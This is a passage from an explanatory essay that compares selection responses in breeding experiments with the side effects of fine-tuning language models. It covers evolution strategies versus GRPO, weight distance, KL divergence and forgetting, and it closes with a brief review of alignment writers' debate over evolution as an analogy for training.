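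$G$ can also change quickly. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) analysed *Brassica rapa* plants after three generations of selection for tall or short stems. The genetic variance of height was about 2.8 cm² in the tall line and about 23 cm² in an unselected control line, so the same selection gradient would produce only about an eighth of the direct response in the tall line.

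The equation predicted the direction of change for height and for most of the 12 scent compounds measured. Flower size was genetically correlated with height, so it should have increased in the tall line and decreased in the short one. Instead, it increased in the short line and barely changed in the tall one.

Even without selection, mutation and *genetic drift*, the random change in which variants get passed on, alter $G$ within tens to hundreds of generations, according to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*. Drift also changes the average traits directly, which $G\beta$ does not include. Some of the difference between the inland and coastal snakes could therefore be due to chance.

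### Why one can't split a weight difference directly

$G\beta$ lists changes by trait, so one can separate the selected trait from the rest. This doesn't work for a weight difference, because its entries are changes in individual weights, which aren't labelled with the tasks they serve. One can use the Jacobian $J(x)$ to separate the part of a small weight change that affects the target output from the part that doesn't, but this relies on information about behaviour.

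Even this doesn't separate targeted from untargeted change. In the two-weight network, the whole step is in the direction of $J(x)$, so all of the weight change counts as targeted. Yet the step also changes the output on $x'$ by half as much as it changes the output on $x$. If the network had a third weight that affected neither output and drifted by 5 during training, that weight would account for 99.8% of the squared weight distance without causing any side effect.

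Attempts to protect old abilities have a similar problem. Hidekel and Raviv trained a network on five digit-recognition tasks, one after another, with a shared output layer. Its final accuracy was 19.7% with no protection. Two methods that penalise changes to weights did little better, with 19.8% for elastic weight consolidation and 22.2% for Synaptic Intelligence. A method that preserved the network's earlier outputs reached 80.3%. They argue that rating weights individually doesn't reliably protect the vulnerable combinations of outputs. But Benjamin and colleagues found that Synaptic Intelligence did as well as an output penalty in their experiments, so the result depends on the tasks.

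### Comparing runs at the same gain

The equations explain how side effects arise, but in a large language model or a whole animal, researchers usually have to measure them. Runs that learn little also tend to change little else, so a fair comparison requires measuring side effects at the same gain on the target. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of language models with different settings and plotted performance on earlier tasks against performance on the new one. For each method, they drew a *Pareto frontier* through the runs that no other run beat on one axis without doing worse on the other.

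The models trained by RL kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced earlier abilities even when the gain on the new task was small. In science and tool use, it preserved some earlier ability at first, but performance on earlier tasks fell rapidly as accuracy on the new task rose. A comparison at a single accuracy level would not have shown this difference.

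A method can look better on a frontier because the researchers tried more settings for it. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee an equal change in behaviour on the target task, as the parity example showed.

Breeders can also compare lines at the same gain instead of after the same number of generations. The two Longshanks lines had almost equal gains in tibia length, but one lost more than twice as much body mass as the other, so lines under the same selection can have different side effects.

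### The off-target ratio

When runs have different gains, one can divide the change outside the target by the change on it:

$$\rho=\frac{D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}}}$$

Both changes must be in comparable units. In the two-trait example, $\rho$ is $0.1/0.2=0.5$, or $G_{12}/G_{11}$. In the Longshanks mice from the gait study, the ratio was 0.52 for the femur and 0.87 for the humerus.

Hoy and colleagues calculate a ratio of untargeted to targeted change for models that learn several tasks in turn. After each stage, they use KL divergence to measure how much the model's outputs have changed on the task just trained and, on average, on the other three. They add up each measure over all the stages, then divide the total for the other tasks by the total for the trained tasks. A ratio near zero means that most of the change was on the trained tasks, and a ratio near one means that outputs on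 the other tasks changed about as much.

The ratio depends on the distance used. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the output change, so output changes of 0.2 and 0.1, which have a ratio of 0.5, could have a ratio of about 0.25 when measured in KL. Ratios from studies that use different distances are therefore not directly comparable.

The ratio of untargeted to targeted change also becomes unstable when the target has hardly changed. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) describes medaka fish bred for large or small size for six generations. The line selected for small size did not differ significantly in length from the control line, but it evolved earlier maturity. Dividing the change in maturity by a change in length close to zero would give a huge ratio that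 is of little use for understanding the selection.

Hoy and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the changes across stages before dividing. If the off-target change is 0.1 in each of two stages, and the on-target changes are 1 and 0.01, the average of the two ratios is 5.05 but the ratio of the sums is 0.20. When the total on-target change is close to zero, it's better to report the on-target and off-target changes separately.

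The ratio of off-target change to gain can also be misleading when some off-target change happens regardless of the gain. Suppose every run has an off-target change of 1 unit, plus 0.5 for each unit of gain. Runs with gains of 1, 2 and 4 then have ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75, so the run that changed the most appears the most targeted. Plotting off-target change against gain would show all three runs on one line with a slope of 0.5.

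Schoustra and colleagues made a similar plot for their fungus, but used total phenotypic change instead of off-target change. The correlation between phenotypic change and fitness gain was 0.36 in small populations and 0.17 in large ones, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Some of the measured traits probably contributed to fitness, so the plot does not isolate off-target change.

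### How much changes without a target

A *null run* estimates how much change happens without targeting. In breeding, this is a control line kept under the same conditions as the selected line, except that the breeder chooses its parents without regard to the target trait. The control mice in the Longshanks experiment are an example.

One control line may not be enough, because drift affects it too. Le Rouzic and colleagues use a formula for the variance caused by drift. For a population with an effective size of 30, close to that of their fish, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 after six generations for the average of a trait with genetic variance 1. For the difference between two such lines, the standard deviation is 0.63. The expected side effect in the two-trait example is 0.6 over six generations, so comparing one selected line with one control could easily fail to reveal it,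 and several lines of each kind would help.

Le Rouzic and colleagues also simulated drift and found that it could not explain the mismatch between their fish and the predictions. But even the control fish were under unwanted selection for early maturity, because the breeders discarded immature fish from all three lines.

For RL, a control run can use the same prompts, settings and number of steps but reward answers at random. Random rewards don't favour any particular answer, so the reward part of the update averages zero, although individual updates still move the weights. Any consistent change must come from something else in the procedure, such as weight decay. The control doesn't match real training exactly, because the reward part of GRPO's update is zero when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward. That happens more often as a model masters its task, while random rewards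 continue to differ.

A null run is harder to design for supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns something from any fixed set of answers. Hoy and colleagues used a different kind of control. They moved the weights in random directions and tested the model at various distances. This shows how an undirected weight change of a given size affects the model, but not how far a training procedure would move the weights without a useful reward.

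One should subtract the null run's average change trait by trait or task by task, rather than subtracting one total distance from another. If selection changes one trait by 4 and an environmental trend changes another by 3, the total L2 distance is 5. Subtracting the null run's distance of 3 leaves 2, only half of the change caused by selection.

### Disagreement about the target

All these methods require researchers to decide what the target was. This can be difficult in wild populations, because a trait may be correlated with fitness without being under direct selection (Kingsolver and Schemske, 1991). Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that $\Delta\bar z=G\beta$ covers only measured traits.

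In the two-trait example, suppose that all the variation is inherited, so that $P=G$. A researcher who measured only the second trait would estimate its selection gradient as 0.1 and correctly predict a change of 0.1. But the researcher would call this a direct response, when all of it came from selection on the first trait.

Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, recounts the argument that biologists should treat a selection gradient as a provisional hypothesis and test it experimentally. For example, males in good condition might both grow longer tails and attract more mates, even if females paid no attention to tails. Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds and found that longer tails did increase mating success.

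Developers know their training objective but may still disagree about which abilities count as part of the target. When Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, it also became much better at planning. This gain is untargeted if the target was mathematics, but targeted if it was reasoning in general. Choosing the on-target tests before seeing the results at least prevents researchers from reclassifying an awkward change.

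### Distances do not distinguish harm from improvement

A distance measures improvements and harms alike, even when it excludes the targeted change. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) compares two small language models trained on the same general conversations. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one model lost up to 16.0 percentage points and the other gained up to 10.9. Measured by absolute size, both models had large side effects, but only the first got worse at mathematics.

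In a signed average, however, gains can cancel out losses. After Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks with evolution strategies, its MMLU score fell by 3.7 points and its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose by 2.2. The signed average is a loss of 0.75 points, while the average absolute change is 2.95. Reporting the loss and the gain separately avoids both problems and lets readers decide whether better instruction-following makes up for the lost knowledge.

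## Gradient training and evolution strategies compared on the same model

When two methods train copies of the same language model, they change the same list of weights, so their weight distances are at least in the same units. Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO are useful to compare because both learn only from rewards and can reach similar accuracy, but ES moves the weights much further.

### One update of each method

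For each ES update, Hoy and colleagues make 30 copies of the current model and add random noise to every weight of each copy. Let $\epsilon_i$ be a list of independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one for each weight. Copy $i$ then has the weights $\theta_t+\sigma\epsilon_i$, with $\sigma=0.0015$. All the copies answer the same 200 training prompts, and copy $i$ earns an average reward $R_i$. The update is

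$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\frac{\alpha}{N}\big(Z_1\epsilon_1+\dots+Z_N\epsilon_N\big),\qquad Z_i=(R_i-\mu_R)/\sigma_R$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.00075. With only two copies, earning 0.6 and 0.4, the values of $Z$ would be 1 and −1. The model would move towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's. Unlike natural selection, ES keeps none of the copies and blends their noise into a single model.

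GRPO adds no noise to the weights. It draws several answers to each prompt from one model, eight in this study, and standardises their rewards in the same way. If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The gradient for a prompt $x$ is initially

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$. GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model's probabilities, and the AdamW optimiser rescales the gradient before applying it.

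A weight that has no effect on the probabilities of the sampled answers has a gradient of zero, so GRPO hardly changes it. ES changes it anyway because it adds noise to every weight.

### Similar accuracy, different side effects

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks, with 200 prompts for each: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on each task, the accuracies were:

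| Model | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| ES, 100 steps | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| ES, 300 steps | 78.6% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% |

They then trained one model on the four tasks in turn. With 300 ES steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks fell sharply, so they used 100 steps in the rest of the comparison. They therefore chose the 100-step version partly because it forgot less. That version used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO.

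At the four checkpoints, one after each task, the weight change under ES was between 87 and 107 times as large as under GRPO. Other measures of the same runs give a less uniform picture:

| Measure | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| L2 weight change after four tasks | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| KL(trained ‖ original) on Countdown, after training on Countdown only | 0.21 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Off-target KL ratio over four tasks | 0.533 ± 0.407 | 0.228 ± 0.108 |
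| Change in MMLU after four tasks | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change in IFEval after four tasks | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

ES moved the model's weights farther than GRPO did, but GRPO produced a larger KL divergence on the first task. ES did more harm to general knowledge (MMLU), and GRPO did more harm to instruction-following (IFEval). The MMLU result is more reliable because ES had a net loss of about 520 correct answers on 14,042 questions, while GRPO's loss on IFEval was only seven of 541 prompts.

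The off-target ratio was 2.3 times as large under ES. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds. The difference between the averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so three runs are too few to show that ES is generally less targeted.

When GRPO trained the model on chemistry, the KL shift on BoolQ had a median of 0.038 nats across seeds, but one seed reached 4.431. Under ES, the same shift stayed between 0.086 and 0.127 nats. Because of that one seed, GRPO had a larger mean shift than ES despite its smaller median.

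Some of the off-target KL under ES accompanied improvements. Training on mathematics with ES shifted the model's chemistry answers by an average of 0.62 nats, compared with 0.01 with GRPO. Chemistry accuracy under ES rose from 64.4% to 69.5% during that stage, before the model had trained on chemistry.

KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Hoy and colleagues put the newer model first, but the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor* was the KL divergence with the newer model second, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

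A repetition on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one seed, gave another mismatch, in which the ES model forgot more than the GRPO model but had changed less by average KL. After all four tasks, the KL from the original model, averaged over the tasks, was 0.85 nats under ES and 1.04 under GRPO. Accuracy on Countdown, the first task, had fallen from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and risen from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

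### Predicting the distance without knowing the task

The weight distance under ES turns out to be almost independent of what the model learns. To see why, suppose that the reward has nothing to do with the noise, so that each $Z_i$ is independent of $\epsilon_i$. For given values of $Z$, the change in any one weight is a sum of independent bell-curve draws, and its variance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{N}$$

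The sum of the $Z_i^2$ is exactly $N$ because of how the rewards are standardised. Adding up the variances of all $d$ weights gives an expected squared distance of $\alpha^2d/N$ for one update. Successive updates are independent, so their variances add as well, and after $T$ updates

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

This is a *random walk*, in which the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Qwen3-4B has 4.02 billion weights, so with $\alpha=0.00075$ and $N=30$ the squared distance should grow by 75.4 per step. The square roots can be compared with the distances that Hoy and colleagues measured:

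| Stage | ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 |
| After mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 |
| After chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 |
| After BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 |

The prediction is within 1% at every stage, although it uses no information about puzzles, mathematics, chemistry or reading. The distance depends mostly on the step size, population size, number of steps and number of weights. Quadrupling the population would halve the distance, and quadrupling the number of weights would double it, with the other settings unchanged.

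Longer runs of 500 steps on Countdown confirmed the law. The squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in Qwen and 2.4% faster in Llama. Under GRPO, the squared distance levelled off within about 50 steps. By step 79, ES had moved Qwen's weights about 72 times farther than GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues give the figure as 5,200, which is the ratio of the squared distances.

The law did not hold for the weights that set the scale of the network's internal signals. In Llama, most of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, as one would expect if the reward constrained them. But there are so few of them that they barely affect the total.

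Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER-ES*, reach a similar result from a more general argument. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular useful one, and a realistic number of copies does not help much. Most of each update is therefore unrelated to the task, and these unrelated changes add up. In their method, the algorithm instead searches over ways of combining a few short GRPO updates, which reduces the search to 960 numbers for a model with half a billion weights.

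ES improves the model, so its change to the parameters can't be only a random walk. Hoy and colleagues describe this change as a small useful part, similar to what gradient training would find, plus a large random part. The distances fit this description, but the angle between the ES and gradient-training changes suggests that their useful parts have little in common.

The GRPO change had a length of 1.00. If the ES change after Countdown had contained all of it, the cosine of the angle between the two changes would be about $1/87$, or 0.011. The measured cosine was 0.0001, so ES moved only about 0.009 in GRPO's direction, less than 1% of the distance that GRPO moved. Chance alone would produce a movement of about 0.001 in that direction, so the overlap is probably real but very small. ES may have solved the task through different weights, or much of GRPO's change may also have been unnecessary.

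### What random movement does to behaviour

A long random walk through weight space can leave a model's answers on a particular test almost unchanged. A test of 1,000 questions depends on at most 1,000 directions in that space. After 100 ES steps, the total random movement has a length of 87, but the part along those directions typically has a length of only 0.04.

The Fisher matrix $F$ turns this into an estimate of behavioural change. A random walk changes each weight with variance $\alpha^2T/N$, so for small changes the expected KL divergence is

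$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta\big]=\frac{\alpha^2T}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,F}{2d}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. For purely random movement in one model, behavioural change is therefore proportional to squared weight distance, and the exchange rate is half the average sensitivity of a weight. Gradient training has no such fixed rate, because it does not pick its directions at random.

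Training on Countdown shifted the model's BoolQ answers by 0.133 nats with evolution strategies (ES) and by 0.049 nats with GRPO, a gradient method. Per unit of squared weight distance, however, GRPO shifted the answers about 2,800 times as much as ES did.

Even within ES, KL did not grow in proportion to the squared distance. Before any training on BoolQ, the average KL on that task was 0.133, 0.355 and 0.545 nats at the first three checkpoints. Proportional growth would have given only about 0.27 and 0.39 at the second and third. Perhaps the useful part of the updates also changed these answers, or the steps had become too large for the approximation.

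The formula also shows why random movement can do harm, because even though each direction may matter very little, the effects of billions of directions add up. To test this, Hoy and colleagues moved the model's weights various distances along the ES change, the GRPO change and random directions, then measured its general abilities. Beyond a certain distance, these abilities declined whether or not the direction was related to the task. The ES and random directions did similar damage at similar distances. The GRPO direction did damage at shorter distances, but GRPO training had moved the weights only a short way along it.

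### Does the distance cause the forgetting?

Abdi and colleagues attribute forgetting under ES to updates that are both large and dense. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown puzzles, GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values, while ES moved nearly all of them. Countdown accuracy under ES was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, kept falling. One would expect this if learning had stopped but the random walk had continued. But this is an association in one model on one held-out test, and the model could also have been overfitting the 200 puzzles in the later steps.

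Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) favour overfitting as the explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and a fourth on the harder DeepScaleR collection. They gave ES and GRPO the same amount of computation. ES ended 40.7 to 44.1 times farther from the starting weights than GRPO, yet performance on other tasks largely held up.

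How well it held up depends on the score. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single answer is correct, and *Pass@32* is the chance that at least one of 32 is. For the models trained on GSM8K, Ba and colleagues report these average changes on five other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Pass@1, ES | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@32, ES | Pass@32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
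| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

GRPO has better side effects than ES when measured by Pass@1, but ES has better side effects when measured by Pass@32. Someone who needs one reliable answer would prefer the GRPO models, while someone who can check many attempts would prefer the ES models.

ES also learned less of the target task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pass@1 on GSM8K rose by 2.9 points under ES and 7.8 under GRPO, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 0.8 points under ES. Because the gains were unequal, these results can't show that ES would have kept the model's other abilities equally well if it had learned as much as GRPO. They do show that the weights can move more than 40 times as far without broad forgetting.

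Ba and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the loss, since Abdi and colleagues used so little training data, but they do not test this directly. Overfitting also does not explain why GRPO trained on the same 200 puzzles without losing accuracy on HellaSwag. The small KL penalty that Abdi and colleagues used with GRPO might have protected it. But Hoy and colleagues used no such penalty, with 200 prompts per task, and MMLU scores still declined steadily only under ES. If overfitting caused these losses, it must have affected ES much more than GRPO.

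The random-walk law suggests another explanation, that the ES models of Ba and colleagues did not move as far. The typical change in a single weight, $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$, allows a rough comparison between models of different sizes. For Ba and colleagues, one can estimate this typical change from the share of changes below various thresholds.

| Study | ES step size | Typical change per weight | Result on held-out tests |
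|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | 0.00025 | about 0.0008 to 0.0012 | Largely unchanged |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 0.00075 | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, 500 steps | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.00075 | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |

The smallest movement went with the least forgetting, but the model that moved furthest lost less than the one trained by Abdi and colleagues. The models, training data and tests all differ, so there is no reason to expect that each model can move the same distance without forgetting. The 300-step version of ES also suggests that more movement goes with more forgetting. Over four tasks it would take 1,200 steps, with a typical change of 0.0047 per weight, and it forgot the most of any version.

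Ba and colleagues also argue that much of the distance doesn't matter, because only a small subset of larger changes produces the gain. They reset the smallest changes to zero and tested the model again. In Llama-3.2-3B, resetting 78% of the changed weights reduced accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.1 points. Because these changes were so small, removing them shortened the total distance by just 17%. When they reset 93%, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.4%, close to the original model's 77.7%.

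A random walk would produce nearly the same small share of large changes, so that share alone is not evidence of structure. If the changes followed a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.0008, 79% would be smaller than 0.001 in magnitude and 94% smaller than 0.0015. The reported shares for Llama-3.2-3B are 78% and 93%. A useful comparison would be to keep a random selection of changes with the same total length and see whether as much of the gain remains.

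Rounding in the number format probably also had some influence on where the largest ES changes appeared in the model trained on DeepScaleR. Most of them were in the normalization weights, and 144 weights tied at a change of exactly 1/64, which is very unlikely with continuous noise.

Other work disputes that the losses are permanent. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes them as performance drift that often reverses as ES training continues, and argues that reinforcement learning can cause it too. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) maintains that ES can preserve existing abilities, though the company develops ES and so has an interest in that conclusion. In the runs by Hoy and colleagues, however, the MMLU score under ES fell at all four stages, from 77.5% to 77.0%, 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8%.

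Two experiments could separate the effects of random movement from those of overfitting. The first would be to run ES with rewards assigned at random. The law would hold exactly, so the weights would move as far as usual, but the model would have nothing to overfit. If HellaSwag or MMLU scores fell by the usual amount, random movement would be enough to explain the drop.

In the second, they would increase the number of copies from 30 to 120 without changing the step size or number of steps. If the reward changed linearly with the weights, the expected progress per step would stay the same, but the random distance would halve. Ba and colleagues have shown that population size can have little effect on the target task. After 300 updates on GSM8K, their 1.5-billion-weight model earned an average reward of 0.839 with 16 copies and 0.844 with 64. By the random-walk law, the model trained with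 16 copies had moved about twice as far.

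## Why weight distances cannot be compared between organisms and networks

Percentage changes in a model's weights and percentage differences between genomes are on unrelated scales. Ba and colleagues express each model's weight change as a share of the L2 norm of its starting weights. On this scale, ES moved their four models by 1.9% to 4.2%, and GRPO moved them by 0.05% to 0.10%. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.3% of the bases that align. These figures do not show that a single ES run changes a model more than millions of years of separate evolution changed the two apes, or that GRPO changes it much less, because one can raise or lower each percentage without altering the model or the apes.

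### Ratios of lengths and shares of sites

The percentage for a model depends on how far each weight moved. The percentage for the apes is a count, since a base either differs or doesn't. One could also count changed weights. When Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, 96% of its weights moved by more than 0.00001 under ES, and 12% did under GRPO. By this count, even GRPO changed far more than 1.3% of the model.

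To go the other way and give the apes a ratio of lengths, someone has to write the bases as numbers. One common code uses four entries per base, with a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the others. A substitution then changes two entries by 1. If a share $p$ of $L$ sites differs, the relative L2 distance is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2pL}}{\sqrt{L}}=\sqrt{2p}$$

which is 16% for $p=0.013$. Another option is to number the bases, and then the result depends on where the numbering starts. The figures below assume that all bases are equally common and that each is equally likely to replace any other.

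| Code for A, C, G and T | Relative L2 distance between the species |
|---|---|
| Four entries of 0 or 1 | 16% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7.6% |
| 101, 102, 103, 104 | 0.20% |
| 1,001, 1,002, 1,003, 1,004 | 0.02% |

The same sites differ in every row, but the measured distance between the apes depends on where the numbering starts. It is larger than any ES model's distance from its starting point when the numbering starts at 1, and smaller than any GRPO model's when it starts at 1,001.

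Inert material also changes the percentages. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. If human and chimpanzee genomes were 40 times their present size, and the extra DNA were identical in both, they would differ at only 0.03% of sites. In practice, the extra DNA would collect mutations that selection would not remove, so the percentage might even rise.

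The effect of inert weights on relative distance depends on the training method. Suppose someone doubles the size of a network by adding weights that are as large as the others but don't affect its outputs. ES adds noise to these weights too, so its relative distance stays about the same. GRPO hardly moves them, so its relative distance falls by about 29%.

### Two descendants, or before and after

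The ape figure compares two descendants of a common ancestor, whereas the model figure compares a descendant with its ancestor. Two models trained separately from the same starting weights would be a closer counterpart to the apes. Training Qwen3-4B on Countdown with ES moved it 87 units from its starting weights. By the random-walk law, two such models would be about 123 units apart rather than 174, because the squared distances of independent random walks add.

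DNA distances, once corrected for repeated mutations, add up along the branches of a family tree without being squared. Retzlaff and Stadler call such distances *additive* and prove that only a linear rescaling preserves this property in general. One could therefore choose an additive scale for each system, using substitutions per site for genomes and squared L2 distance for models that drift at random. But additivity doesn't fix the size of the unit, so it doesn't determine how much squared weight distance equals one substitution per site. Retzlaff and Stadler also point out that without a model of how a system changes, we don't know how to quantify distances within it. Comparing genomes with networks would require a single model that covered both mutation and training, and nobody has one.

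Members of a species also differ genetically from one another, whereas a saved model is a single list of weights. Suppose 90% of the chromosomes in a selected population carry a certain variant, compared with 10% in a control population. Two chromosomes from different populations will differ at that site 82% of the time, but two from the same population will differ 18% of the time, so part of the 82% is ordinary variation within populations. Selection can produce such a shift without any new mutation. For example, the founders of the Longshanks lines were genetically diverse, so breeding could lengthen bones by making variants that some founders already had more common.

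### Genome or synapses?

It is also unclear what in an animal corresponds to a weight. Training changes a network's weights, and the network uses those same weights to compute its outputs. In animals, selection changes the genome, but the brain computes with *synapses*, the connections between neurons, which learning can alter during a lifetime.

Zador argues that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion bases, and each can store two bits, so it holds no more than about 1 GB. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. To name the target of one synapse takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, so a full list would take

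$$10^{14}\times 37=3.7\times10^{15}\text{ bits}$$

Zador describes this as at least six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold, though his figures give a factor of about 600,000, slightly less than that. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap for the human cortex at five to six orders of magnitude. On either estimate, the genome must contain rules for building a brain instead of a wiring list. Zador calls this compression the *genomic bottleneck*.

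The bottleneck matters for measurement because evolution can pass on complex behaviour only through those rules. Zador cites deer mice, whose species dig burrows of different shapes. Pups raised by mothers of another species still grow up to dig the burrows of their biological parents. The relevant parameters are therefore in the genome for a side effect of selection on burrowing, but in the synapses for a side effect of something a mouse learned last week.

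Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial system in which one can measure both the genome and the connection strengths it produces. They gave every unit of an image classifier a ten-digit binary label. Small "genomic" networks took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. These networks had 1,973 parameters in total and generated a classifier with 636,010, which recognised 94% of handwritten digits without further training. The same classifier reached about 98% when trained in the ordinary way.

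This system has two parameter distances, one over 1,973 numbers and another over 636,010. For a small genomic change $\delta g$, the change in the connections is $\delta w=D\,\delta g$, where $D$ contains the derivatives of the connections with respect to the genomic parameters. Their lengths are related by

$$\|\delta w\|^2=\delta g^\top D^\top D\,\delta g$$

Shuvaev and colleagues could calculate $D$ because their substitute for development is a neural network, which they say is not a realistic model of development. Nobody knows $D$ for a mouse, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* calls it a mystery how development turns a genome into circuits for particular tasks. The same genome may also produce different brains, as it can in a later version of the model, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), where the genomic parameters specify a probability distribution for each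 connection.

*The Genomic Code* (2024) suggests another counterpart by treating the genes as a network, with regulatory interactions as the connections and the strength of molecular binding as the weights. Binding strengths are continuous, so they resemble a model's weights more than DNA letters do. But a single base change might alter a binding strength greatly or not at all, so a distance between binding strengths would differ from a distance between sequences.

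Synapses are in one respect a more natural choice for the comparison, since brains compute with synapses much as networks compute with weights. But the neurons of two mice do not match one to one, so the synapse strengths of one mouse cannot be subtracted from those of the other. The comparison is much easier between worms of the species *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which have only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every member of an inbred strain. Even so, the strength of a worm's synapse is a physical quantity, and there is no rule for how large a change in it equals a change of 0.001 in a model's weight.

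### The dispute over evolution and training

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue intended goals, also disagree about what evolution corresponds to in machine learning. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the argument that evolution is like a loss function, that humans do not want to minimise that loss, and that AI systems will therefore not want to minimise theirs. It objects that evolution has no goals, so comparing it to a loss function is strained.

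Steve Byrnes proposes a different mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares evolution to the engineers who build a model, the genome to the training code they write, lifetime learning to the training run, and an adult's thought and behaviour to the trained model. On this mapping, comparing genome distance with weight distance is like comparing the number of characters edited in a program with the resulting change in a model's weights. Changing a learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 deletes one character but can alter every weight the program produces.

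Byrnes mainly argues about how people will build artificial general intelligence, not about how to measure side effects. He accepts that evolution and reinforcement learning both have an outer process that edits an inner algorithm. Zador sees a closer parallel between evolution and training. He describes evolution as an outer loop around lifetime learning and argues that artificial networks have to do the work of both loops. He thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for their supervised learning.

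Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation together take billions of learning steps, but the results are lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes how common each trait is. A fine-tuned model can instead pass all its weights to the next round of training. This contrast is a little too sharp, because animals also teach their young and leave them nests, dams and other altered surroundings, but organisms and networks do differ in which changes accumulate.

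Pope's conclusion concerns how quickly AI abilities will grow. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* restates it as the claim that evolution is irrelevant to such forecasts if we understand what caused the jump in human abilities and that cause does not apply to AI. Someone who doubts either condition can still treat human evolution as evidence. One can also reject evolution as a model of training and still use it as an example of an optimising process that produced something unintended. None of these positions requires a common unit of parameter change, so settling the dispute would not make weight and genome distances comparable.

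Fine-tuning fits neither mapping perfectly. It adjusts the connections that do the computing, as learning does, but later models can start from the adjusted connections, as later generations inherit a genome. Zador notes that reusing a trained network usually transfers all or much of its connection matrix, whereas animals pass on much less information.

### Repairs by ratio, sensitivity and information

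Although relative distance has no units, it isn't a reliable way to compare even language models with one another. In the three models that Ba and colleagues trained on GSM8K with ES, a typical weight moved by about 0.0008 in each, yet the relative distances were 1.9%, 3.7% and 4.2%. The difference comes almost entirely from the starting weights, which were about twice as large in the model with the smallest relative distance.

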